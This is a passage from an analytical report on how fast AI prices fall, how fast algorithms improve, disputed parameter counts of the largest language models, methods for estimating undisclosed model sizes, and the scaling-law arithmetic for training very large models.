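The last term is the seller's markup. Suppose that over a year a smaller model cuts the arithmetic per token to a third, answers become 20% longer, computing becomes a third cheaper and the markup falls by a quarter. The price of an answer falls to 1/3 × 1.2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.2 of its old level. Cheaper computing alone would have cut the price by only a third.

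Outsiders seldom know a company's markup, so Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models as a control. Anyone with enough chips can run such a model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price near the cost of supply. Prices fell faster among all models than among open-weight ones, and they treated the difference as the effect of shrinking margins. They then divided the open-weight trend by Epoch AI's estimate of the fall in hardware costs, 30% a year, and attributed the rest to algorithms.

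| Yearly fall in price, as a factor | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME-style problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower margins | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Better algorithms, including smaller models | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. Smaller models are one of the main ways these improvements reach customers, but the data can't be used to separate the effect of model size from that of the other improvements.

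The threefold figure for algorithms is similar on both tests and doesn't depend much on the hardware estimate. Using the 49% yearly growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI found for recent AI chips would lower the figure only to about 3.1. The estimate for margins is much weaker because it is a ratio of two uncertain trends, and the open-weight mathematics trend rests on 30 prices, with an interval from 1.9 to 11.3. Some of the 2.5-fold "margin" effect would also be technical progress if companies with closed models have better algorithms than their open-weight rivals, which is possible.

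Margins matter for forecasts because they can't shrink forever. A company that charges three times its costs can cut its price by two-thirds without any technical progress, but only once. To go lower, it must sell at a loss. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected in a comment that investors' money lets AI companies do this, and he expected the price curve to look much flatter with the losses added in. Nobody outside the companies can make that adjustment for each model. In the open-weight trend, the best available check, prices still fall more than fourfold a year on both tests, although companies that host open-weight models may sometimes sell at a loss too.

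### The average model gets cheaper more slowly

Tracking the cheapest model's price shows what a well-informed buyer could pay, but not how prices change across the market. Those prices fall much more slowly, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). Louis Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale. He then estimated how the price per token changed each month for models of equal capability.

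From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given level of AI ability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The popular claim that computing costs halve every year implies a 50% fall, which is faster than the central estimate but within the interval. An index that tracks each model's own price fell only 7% a year, because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price. A customer who stays with the same model therefore benefits little from the decline.

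The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, mostly because of cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

| Study | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | From 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Stanford AI Index | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level, per token | November 2022 to October 2024 | 19-fold |
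| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models at equal scores, per test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
| Zhu | All models at equal capability, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The choice between cheapest and average explains only part of the gap between 13-fold and 1.7-fold. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed capability level. It fell 1.6-fold a year for the median level of January 2025 and 2.3-fold for the top quarter. Models had already reached those levels before then, and older abilities get cheaper more slowly. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the lowest range of science scores fell 1.7-fold a year, while the price of the highest fell 31-fold.

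Estimates also depend on how much customers use each model. For 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu found that the price of a given level of ability fell sevenfold a year when each model counted equally and 22-fold when he weighted models by the tokens customers used. The sample is small, but it suggests that customers move to models that offer better value. A fall of 5- to 13-fold a year is a reasonable estimate for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do a task AI has only recently become able to do, but it is too high for the market as a whole.

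### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency rather than measure it directly. They know roughly how much computation went into training a model and how capable it is, and they credit algorithms with any growth in capability that the computation doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the standard formula as *C* = *A* × *T*, where *C* is capability, *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If capability on this scale grows 12-fold while training compute grows fourfold, algorithms have become three times better.

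Most estimates are for training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2022 analysis by Erdil and Besiroglu, who found that better algorithms doubled the effective amount of computation every nine months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text to compare how well each model predicted the next word with how much training compute it had used. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), or fell 2.8-fold a year.

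Most people use AI for tasks other than predicting words, and researchers seldom run older and newer models on the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links different tests through models that were run on several of them. If models A and B were both run on an easy test, and B and C on a hard one, the results put A and C on the same scale. By this measure, the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, or by half every 4.6 months.

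Some estimates are much higher. A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, is about how fast later developers can match an ability others have already reached. A few unusual models affect its result, and it leaves out closed models because their training compute is unknown. In three capability ranges without the most suspect models, the training compute needed fell 16- to 26-fold a year. The estimates differ so much that sixfold is best treated as a rough central figure.

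A sixfold fall in training compute makes answers cheaper by less than a factor of six. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model's parameter count grows with the square root of its training compute. A model trained with a sixth of the compute can therefore have 1/√6, or about 41%, of the parameters, and each token needs about 2.4 times less arithmetic. That is fairly close to their threefold estimate for inference, which they based on prices, not training compute.

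### Why large developers gain more

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm helps every developer by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper led by Hans Gundlach, found that the factor varies. Earlier work had implied that algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers tested the main improvements on small models and added estimates from other papers, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times.

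Most of the missing gain came from improvements that work better at larger scale. The most important was the switch in 2017 and 2018 from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a commentary on this research, adds that until 2022 developers divided their computing badly between larger models and more training text. Correcting this mistake also helps more at larger scale. Efficiency has risen by a factor of tens of thousands for developers with the most computing, while for small developers algorithms have improved at a rate closer to that of hardware.

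*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the point with an extreme formula, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, in which better algorithms stop helping once their quality (*A*) exceeds the available compute (*T*). Suppose algorithm quality rises from 5 to 20. For a developer with 100 units of compute, *C* quadruples from 500 to 2,000. For a developer with 10 units, *C* only doubles from 50 to 100, because the developer has too little compute to use the rest of the improvement.

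If this is right, algorithmic progress would slow when the growth of computing slows, and forecasts that extend the two trends separately would be too optimistic. But the same paper offers another explanation for the pattern, which is that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more computing each year. If computing stopped growing, they could look for improvements that work at a fixed size. Past data can't show which explanation is correct, because training compute grew throughout the period.

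In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. The largest training run that Our World in Data reported in January 2025 used half that amount.

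In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about the post, backslashN (2026) says the limit includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that the word "most" doesn't rule out the largest models having used more.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. After the announcement, for example, Nesov halved his own guess for one series of Claude models, from the output of about 50,000 H100 chips to about 25,000. If outsiders overestimate training compute by more each year, those using the leftover method will attribute to computing some gains that came from algorithms, and so underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. An error that stays the same size from year to year would not affect the estimated rate.

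Computing is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and developers need it both to discover better algorithms and to use them.

### Leaked tests, expensive frontier models and longer answers

Benchmark questions and answers often end up on the internet, and then in the text developers use to train models. A small, cheap model that has memorised the answers can match a large one's score without matching its ability, which makes the price of that ability seem to fall faster than it did.

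Zhu looked for signs of leakage in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on his scale. Of the nine he could test, six behaved differently for models released in different years, in a way consistent with leakage. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of models, but under his main method it lowered the estimated price fall from 40% a year to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence for a slower fall is stronger under a method that ignores error in the capability scores, where the estimate dropped from 59% to 32%. The rate can change even if the ranking doesn't, because a price index depends on how much better the new models are.

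Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Memorised answers are probably less useful in games than in mathematics, yet Roodman and Bye still found falls of at least sevenfold a year on games. The falls were smaller for games than for mathematics, which may be partly due to leakage in the mathematics tests, or developers may have worked harder on mathematics.

Another objection is that the best abilities remain expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many of them, the best available score costs ten times as much as before. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. When the researchers adjusted for the rising cost of running the models, scores on GPQA Diamond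 improved about half as fast, so about half the apparent progress came with higher spending.

An expensive new ability can still become cheap soon after it appears. On the mathematics test, models that cost $0.10 to run matched the results $1.00 models had achieved three months earlier. Progress on that test and on SWE-bench Verified also depended much less on spending than progress on GPQA Diamond did. But anyone who always needs the best model can't count on their bill falling 13-fold a year, or even falling at all.

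Studies that use prices per token don't capture the added cost of longer answers. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure and the results of Gundlach and colleagues do, because both count the tokens each model used. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. He had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to all the earlier months, and his data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices. His result neither confirms nor contradicts the 13-fold fall.

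Even a price per test question leaves out much of the cost of real work. A company that uses AI to write software also pays for failed attempts, programs that check the results and the time of the people who approve them. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article predicted that the cost of a completed and checked task would fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. If a task costs $5 for the AI and $5 for checking, a 13-fold fall in the AI's cost alone lowers the total from $10 to about $5.38, less than a twofold drop.

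## How to count the parameters of the largest models

Developers have made AI cheaper partly by making models smaller, yet in the popular argument models also grow towards hundreds of trillions of parameters. Lists of the largest models show very different growth because their compilers count different things. Depending on the counting rules, the largest model by December 2026 had 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 3, 10, 12, 100 or 174 trillion.

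### Rules for counting

Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts: the total and the number active for each token. The gap between them has widened as developers use more and smaller experts. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists both counts for several models. Mixtral, a 2023 model from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion total and 12.9 billion active parameters, and uses two of its eight experts for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active parameters, and uses eight of its 384 experts. Kimi K2's total is 22 times Mixtral's, but its active count is only 2.5 times as high.

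A fair comparison uses the same count for both models, either total parameters or parameters used per token. Kimi K2 has six times as many total parameters as GPT-3, but it uses less than a fifth as many for each token.

A parameter count is also no evidence that anyone trained the model properly. Developers train a useful language model on trillions of tokens, which can take months. Engineers testing only whether a model fits in a computer's memory and how fast it would train can fill the parameters with random numbers, run a few training steps and stop.

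Recommendation systems, which choose videos and adverts, need a separate list. They use a huge lookup table with a row of numbers for every user, video or advert. These numbers are parameters, because training adjusts them, but the system looks up only a few rows at a time and does little arithmetic with them. *Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites a Facebook recommendation model with 12 trillion parameters, more than any language model had at the time.

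To test claims about systems like ChatGPT, a record should cover trained language models and give both counts where they are known. It should also separate sizes that developers documented from those based on executives' remarks or outsiders' estimates.

### The record from 2018 to December 2026

OpenAI and Google at first published the sizes of their largest language models, but OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's, and the leading American companies now keep these figures secret. Most of the recent figures come from Chinese developers who release their models' weights, and from Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models. In July 2026, Musk said Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters and Grok 4.6, still in training, had 2 trillion, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026).

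| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 117 million | all |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | all |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | all |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | a small share |
| M6-10T (Alibaba) | October 2021 | 10 trillion | a small share |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | all |
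| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | undisclosed, estimates above 1 trillion | undisclosed |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | about 3 trillion, inferred from a comparison with Grok 5 | undisclosed |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | mid-2026 | 1.5 trillion, according to Musk | undisclosed |
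| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | at least 50 billion, calculated |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | in training in July 2026 | 2 trillion, according to Musk | undisclosed |
| Grok 5 (xAI) | unreleased | 6 trillion announced, final size unpublished | undisclosed |

According to Moonshot's launch post, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and uses 16 of its 896 experts. If every parameter belonged to an expert and all experts were the same size, each token would use 2.8 trillion × 16/896, or 50 billion parameters. This is a minimum because any parameters that all tokens share would raise the number.

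K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, overtook DeepSeek V4-Pro as the largest open-weight model, according to Caixin's launch report, *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.8 reportedly has 2.4 trillion, but the only source for that number here is a technology blog post, 0dev's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhenwu M890 Supernode Runs 2.4-Trillion-Parameter Qwen3.8 Model*. Caixin's report dates from July 2026, so anyone extending the table would first need to check the open-weight models released since then.

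K3 may not be the largest model a company has released, even among those with a public parameter count. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news article about Grok 5's delay, reports that Musk announced the model in November 2025 with 6 trillion parameters, double the size of the base model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4. Those two models would then have about 3 trillion parameters each, slightly more than K3, and xAI would have halved the size of its main model when it moved to Grok 4.5.

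Musk planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In April he said xAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not specify which would become Grok 5. In November he suggested it might need another two or three months. Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December, and xAI had not published its final total parameter count, its active parameter count or its training compute.

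Even an accurate count can mislead. According to the same article, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had just released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, runs some of its layers repeatedly, and reportedly performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. A model that uses the same parameters several times per token does more arithmetic than its size suggests, so neither the total nor the active count fully describes it.

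### Large counts without a large useful model

Andrew Feldman, the Cerebras chief whose remark helped start the rumour of a 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4, told VentureBeat in August 2021 that Cerebras could "support up to 120 trillion parameters" with a cluster of 192 of its computers. The system could have up to 2.4 petabytes of memory, or 20 bytes per parameter, which is enough to store each parameter and some of the extra numbers used to train it. Cerebras had not trained such a model, and a company can build enough memory for one long before anyone has the computing time to train it.

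The 174 trillion figure comes from BaGuaLu, a system for training models on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) reports that the system could train models with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and had "the capability to train" models with 174 trillion. According to The Decoder, the researchers trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters in an initial test, and it outperformed Google's Switch Transformer. The two larger figures describe the size of model the system could handle.

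Others soon treated the capability as a finished model. The South China Morning Post reported that the team had used the supercomputer to train a model with 174 trillion parameters. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), a survey, lists BaGuaLu among large models "released in recent years". The researchers contributed to the confusion. In the Chinese article *高效训练百万亿参数预训练模型的系统挑战和对策*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues wrote that they had trained a model of that size, while their English abstract says only that such a model "is proposed". Running a few training steps on 174 trillion parameters would justify the Chinese wording, but it would not produce a useful model.

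Four years later, Zhai and other researchers demonstrated the system's successor on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, less than a hundredth of the earlier figure. They used 12,288 GPUs and reached more than 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about twice the speed reported for the 14.5-trillion-parameter test. The successor therefore had far more computing power per parameter.

The 100 trillion figure comes from Persia, a system for training recommendation models at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Lian and colleagues started with a public dataset of 44 million records of how people responded to adverts. To make the model larger, they added randomly generated identifiers, each with its own row in the lookup table. The largest version had 100 trillion parameters in the table but only 12 million in the neural network that made the predictions, about a tenth as many as GPT-1.

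That comes to more than two million parameters for every record in the original data, and the added identifiers were random, so they contained nothing to learn. Lian and colleagues used this version to measure how many examples the system could process per second. The speed stayed stable as the table grew. This was a good test of the system, but they did not measure how well the model predicted anything. The largest model they trained on real data predicted how Kuaishou's users would react to videos. It had 2 trillion parameters in its table and 34 million in its network.

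M6-10T is a harder case because its developers at Alibaba did train a model with 10 trillion parameters. *M6-10T* (2021) reports that the model predicted text better than their earlier model, M6-T. To reduce the computing needed, they first trained a smaller set of parameters that all the layers shared, then gave each layer its own copy and continued training. Most of the 10 trillion parameters therefore began as copies of others.

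Training M6-10T took less than ten days on 512 GPUs. Even if all of these had been A100s, NVIDIA's fastest chips at the time, and had run at full speed throughout, the training would have used at most 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI used more than twice as much to train GPT-3, which has less than a fiftieth as many parameters. M6-10T belongs in a record of trained models, but its place at the top is little evidence of how capable models with 10 trillion parameters can be.

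### Estimating size from price and speed

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's size, outsiders can estimate its active parameters from the price of using it. Processing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Suppose a company charges $1 per million input tokens and rents chips that each cost $3 an hour and do 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A dollar pays for 20 minutes of one chip, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is enough to process a million tokens with a model that has 180 billion active parameters. If half the price is profit, the model can have only 90 billion. If the company also pays half as much for its chips, the estimate returns to 180 billion.

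A model's speed can also be used to estimate its active parameters. Before a model can write a token, the chips have to read those parameters from memory, and a server with eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If the model writes 100 tokens per second for one user, the chips can read at most 270 billion bytes per token. That allows at most 270 billion active parameters at one byte each, or 540 billion at half a byte. The calculation fails if the company spreads the model over more chips, or if it uses a small model to draft several tokens that the large one then checks together.

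In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) puts the uncertainty of size estimates based on price and speed at a factor of two or more. The uncertainty about total size is much larger, because price and speed depend mainly on active parameters. Mixtral has less than four times as many total parameters as active ones, while DeepSeek V4-Pro has about 33 times as many. A model with an estimated 100 billion active parameters could therefore have 360 billion in total at Mixtral's ratio, or 3.3 trillion at DeepSeek V4-Pro's.

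### Estimating size from what a model knows

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tried to estimate models' total number of parameters by testing how many obscure facts they know. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it must have stored a fact such as the year a small museum opened. Earlier experiments suggest that models can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which gives a minimum size for a model that knows a given number of facts. Li's estimates, however, come from comparing models rather than from this minimum.

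Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. The easiest include the capital of Norway, and the hardest ask about little-known rivers and computer scientists whom few people cite. He tested open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to their scores. In the current version of the paper, which uses 93 such models, the line is:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions)

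Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Turning the formula round gives the size of a model from its score:

total parameters in billions = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion. A score one point higher would raise the estimate by 16%.

Two of Li's findings support the method. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for active parameters, which is expected if a model stores facts across all its experts. Newer models also scored no higher on factual questions than older models of the same size. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, rose by about two percentage points a month at a fixed size, so a line fitted to older models' scores on that test would greatly overestimate the size of newer models.

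The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread on social media. Two researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran Li's code for their post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* and found two serious problems.

One problem was in the scoring. Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer to discourage guessing. He wrote that a model's score on a level could fall below zero, but his code raised all negative scores to zero. Suppose a small model gets 20 of 200 hard questions right and 100 wrong, and declines to answer the rest. Its score is −0.4, which the code turns into 0. A large model with 100 right and 40 wrong keeps its 0.3. The gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.3, which flattens the fitted line of score against size. Each extra point of score then corresponds to a larger increase in size, which inflates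 the estimates for models above the range of the data.

The questions were also a problem. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places shared a name. One was about which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

After they fixed both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They warned against trusting the new estimate too, because they took the large change as evidence that the method is unreliable for such models. They confirmed that models' knowledge rises steadily with size, and that total parameters predict it better than active ones, though they thought Li had overstated the difference.

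Li accepted the criticism, removed 89 questions and stopped penalising wrong answers. The revised paper also has estimates under other scoring rules:

| Analysis | Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative scores raised to zero? | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 1 point | yes | 9.7 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | 1 point | no | 1.5 trillion |
| Li, revised version, main result | none | makes no difference | 4.7 trillion |
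| Li, revised version | 1 point | yes | 4.9 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 1 point | no | 1.5 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 2 points | no | 0.97 trillion |

Under the original scoring rule, the revised paper gives 4.9 trillion parameters, so the change in scoring can't explain the whole drop from 9.7 trillion. Li reports that removing the bad questions changed the leading estimates by less than 5%, so most of the remaining drop must have another cause, which the paper does not make clear.

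The 90% range around the main result runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. That range is probably too narrow, because Li's data include only two sizes above a trillion, and the line beyond them is an extrapolation. When Li estimated the size of each open-weight model from the others, 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the true size. The worst estimate was 490 billion for a 70-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, seven times the true size.

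Refusals are another source of error, since a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus, without extended reasoning, are 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the fall to later versions refusing more often and treats such estimates as minimums.

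Li estimates that Grok 3 has 2.1 trillion parameters and Grok 4 has 2.0 trillion, with ranges from about 0.6 to 6.6 trillion. Musk's announcement implies 3 trillion, which is within both ranges. This is only a rough check, because the ranges include almost any plausible size. Kimi K3 would be a better test, because its size is public and it is larger than every model Li used to fit the line.

The estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 no longer has any support. A few trillion is a reasonable guess, with a wide margin of error. But the method is good enough to test the claim about hundreds of trillions. The highest estimate in Li's revised ranking is 5.3 trillion, for GPT-5.5 Pro, with a range that extends to 17.1 trillion. The ranking includes no models from the autumn of 2026, so it can't rule out a larger model released since then.

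### Whether model sizes still double each year

The rough yearly doubling since 2010 describes a large collection of notable models, not only the largest one at each date. Many of the sizes are uncertain. Epoch AI, which collects the data, grades its confidence in each model's figures, as the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explain. A "confident" figure may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of ten and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. If a model has a speculative count of 2 trillion parameters, the true count could therefore be anywhere from about 65 billion to 62 trillion.

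Our World in Data noted that QMoE had the highest parameter count in those records as of January 2025. QMoE is a compressed copy of the Switch Transformer and has the same 1.6 trillion parameters, so that count was first reached four years earlier.

For the largest models, the growth rate depends heavily on which two models one compares:

| From | To | Change in total parameters | Doubling time |
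|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | GPT-3 (May 2020) | 1,500-fold | 2 months |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 16-fold | 18 months |
| Switch Transformer (January 2021) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.75-fold | almost 7 years |
| M6-10T (October 2021) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 72% smaller | none |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.2-fold | 9 months |

Huang's 2021 forecast extended roughly the pace shown in the first row. Growth then slowed sharply, as developers used more of their computing to train models on more text. It has picked up again among Chinese open-weight models, which have recently been more than doubling in size each year.

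If the largest models had doubled in size every year since GPT-3, they would have reached about 12 trillion parameters by July 2026, more than four times as many as K3 has. Yearly doubling from GPT-1 would have produced only 32 billion by then, far fewer than K3 has. GPT-3 is the better starting point for judging recent growth, because the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-3 happened once and is weak evidence of how fast models have grown since.

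Among the models in the record with a known active parameter count, Google's PaLM, from 2022, still has the most, at 540 billion. DeepSeek V4-Pro has three times as many parameters in total as PaLM but uses less than a tenth as many for each token.

Bremmer and Suleyman forecast models with tens of trillions of parameters by about August 2025. No language model with a public size had reached that scale by then, and models with undisclosed sizes probably hadn't either. Among the models in Li's ranking that were available by that date, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest estimate, at 3.0 trillion, with a range that extends up to 9.6 trillion. Bremmer and Suleyman also forecast models above 100 trillion parameters by August 2028. That could still happen, but it would take a model 36 times the size of Kimi K3, or ten times the size of the largest one that xAI was training in 2026.

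## Working out what a model of 100 trillion parameters would need

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what it would take to train, store and run a model of 100 trillion parameters, 36 times the size of Kimi K3. The estimate depends mostly on how many parameters the model uses for each token. A model that uses all 100 trillion needs roughly a hundred to a thousand times as much training compute as one that uses 3% of them.

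### How size, data and computing are related

A rule of thumb gives the computing needed to train a language model:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

During training, processing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, as it does at inference, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so its training should have taken about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI puts the figure at 3 × 10²³.

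*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes the factor of six as a heuristic and counts attention separately. Attention is the arithmetic that relates each token to the ones before it, and it takes more computing as texts get longer. The rule also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning takes additional computing.

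Developers still have to choose the number of tokens. They compare the options by the resulting model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If a model assigns a probability of one half to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39.

A scaling law is a formula for how the average loss falls as models and their training data grow. Researchers fit it to many small training runs and use it to predict large ones. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this form:

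loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even the best possible model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. A fixed computing budget sets the product of *N* and *D*, so a larger model has to train on less text.

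### The Chinchilla result

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Over the next two years, developers made their models much larger but kept training them on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, tested this advice by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best model size for a given amount of computing in three ways. First, they trained models of various sizes on four different amounts of text each and noted which size had the lowest loss for each amount of computing. Second, they fixed nine amounts of computing and varied the model size within each. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the runs. The best model size grew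 in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. A power of 0.50 means that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

The disagreement arose mainly from how Kaplan's team scheduled adjustments to the parameters. Training normally starts with large adjustments and ends with small ones. The team used the same schedule for every run and estimated the results of shorter runs from the middle of long ones, when the adjustments were still large. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this biased their conclusions towards large models trained for fewer steps.

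DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the general knowledge test MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of its 57 subjects. It also beat models with up to 530 billion parameters on most tests. This was only one comparison at large scale, but the gap was wide. A model a quarter of the size is also much cheaper to run, so developers no longer had a reason to pursue size for its own sake.

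| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |

Later work has treated 20 tokens per parameter as a rough guide. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found this ratio nearly optimal on a different collection of text. By its formula, using ten times too many or too few tokens per parameter makes the loss only about 3% higher than the same computing could have achieved.

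The ratio may also change with scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that it stays constant only if α and β are equal. Small differences matter over a long extrapolation. If the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.46 rather than 0.50, a 100-trillion-parameter model needs about 12 times as much computing. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) infers from Meta's report on Llama 3 that the best ratio for a dense model had risen to about 40 by 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

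### If the model uses every parameter

At 20 tokens per parameter, the training rule becomes 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120 × *N*², so a model ten times larger needs a hundred times as much computing. For a dense model with 100 trillion parameters:

- training tokens = 20 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵, or 2,000 trillion
- training compute = 6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

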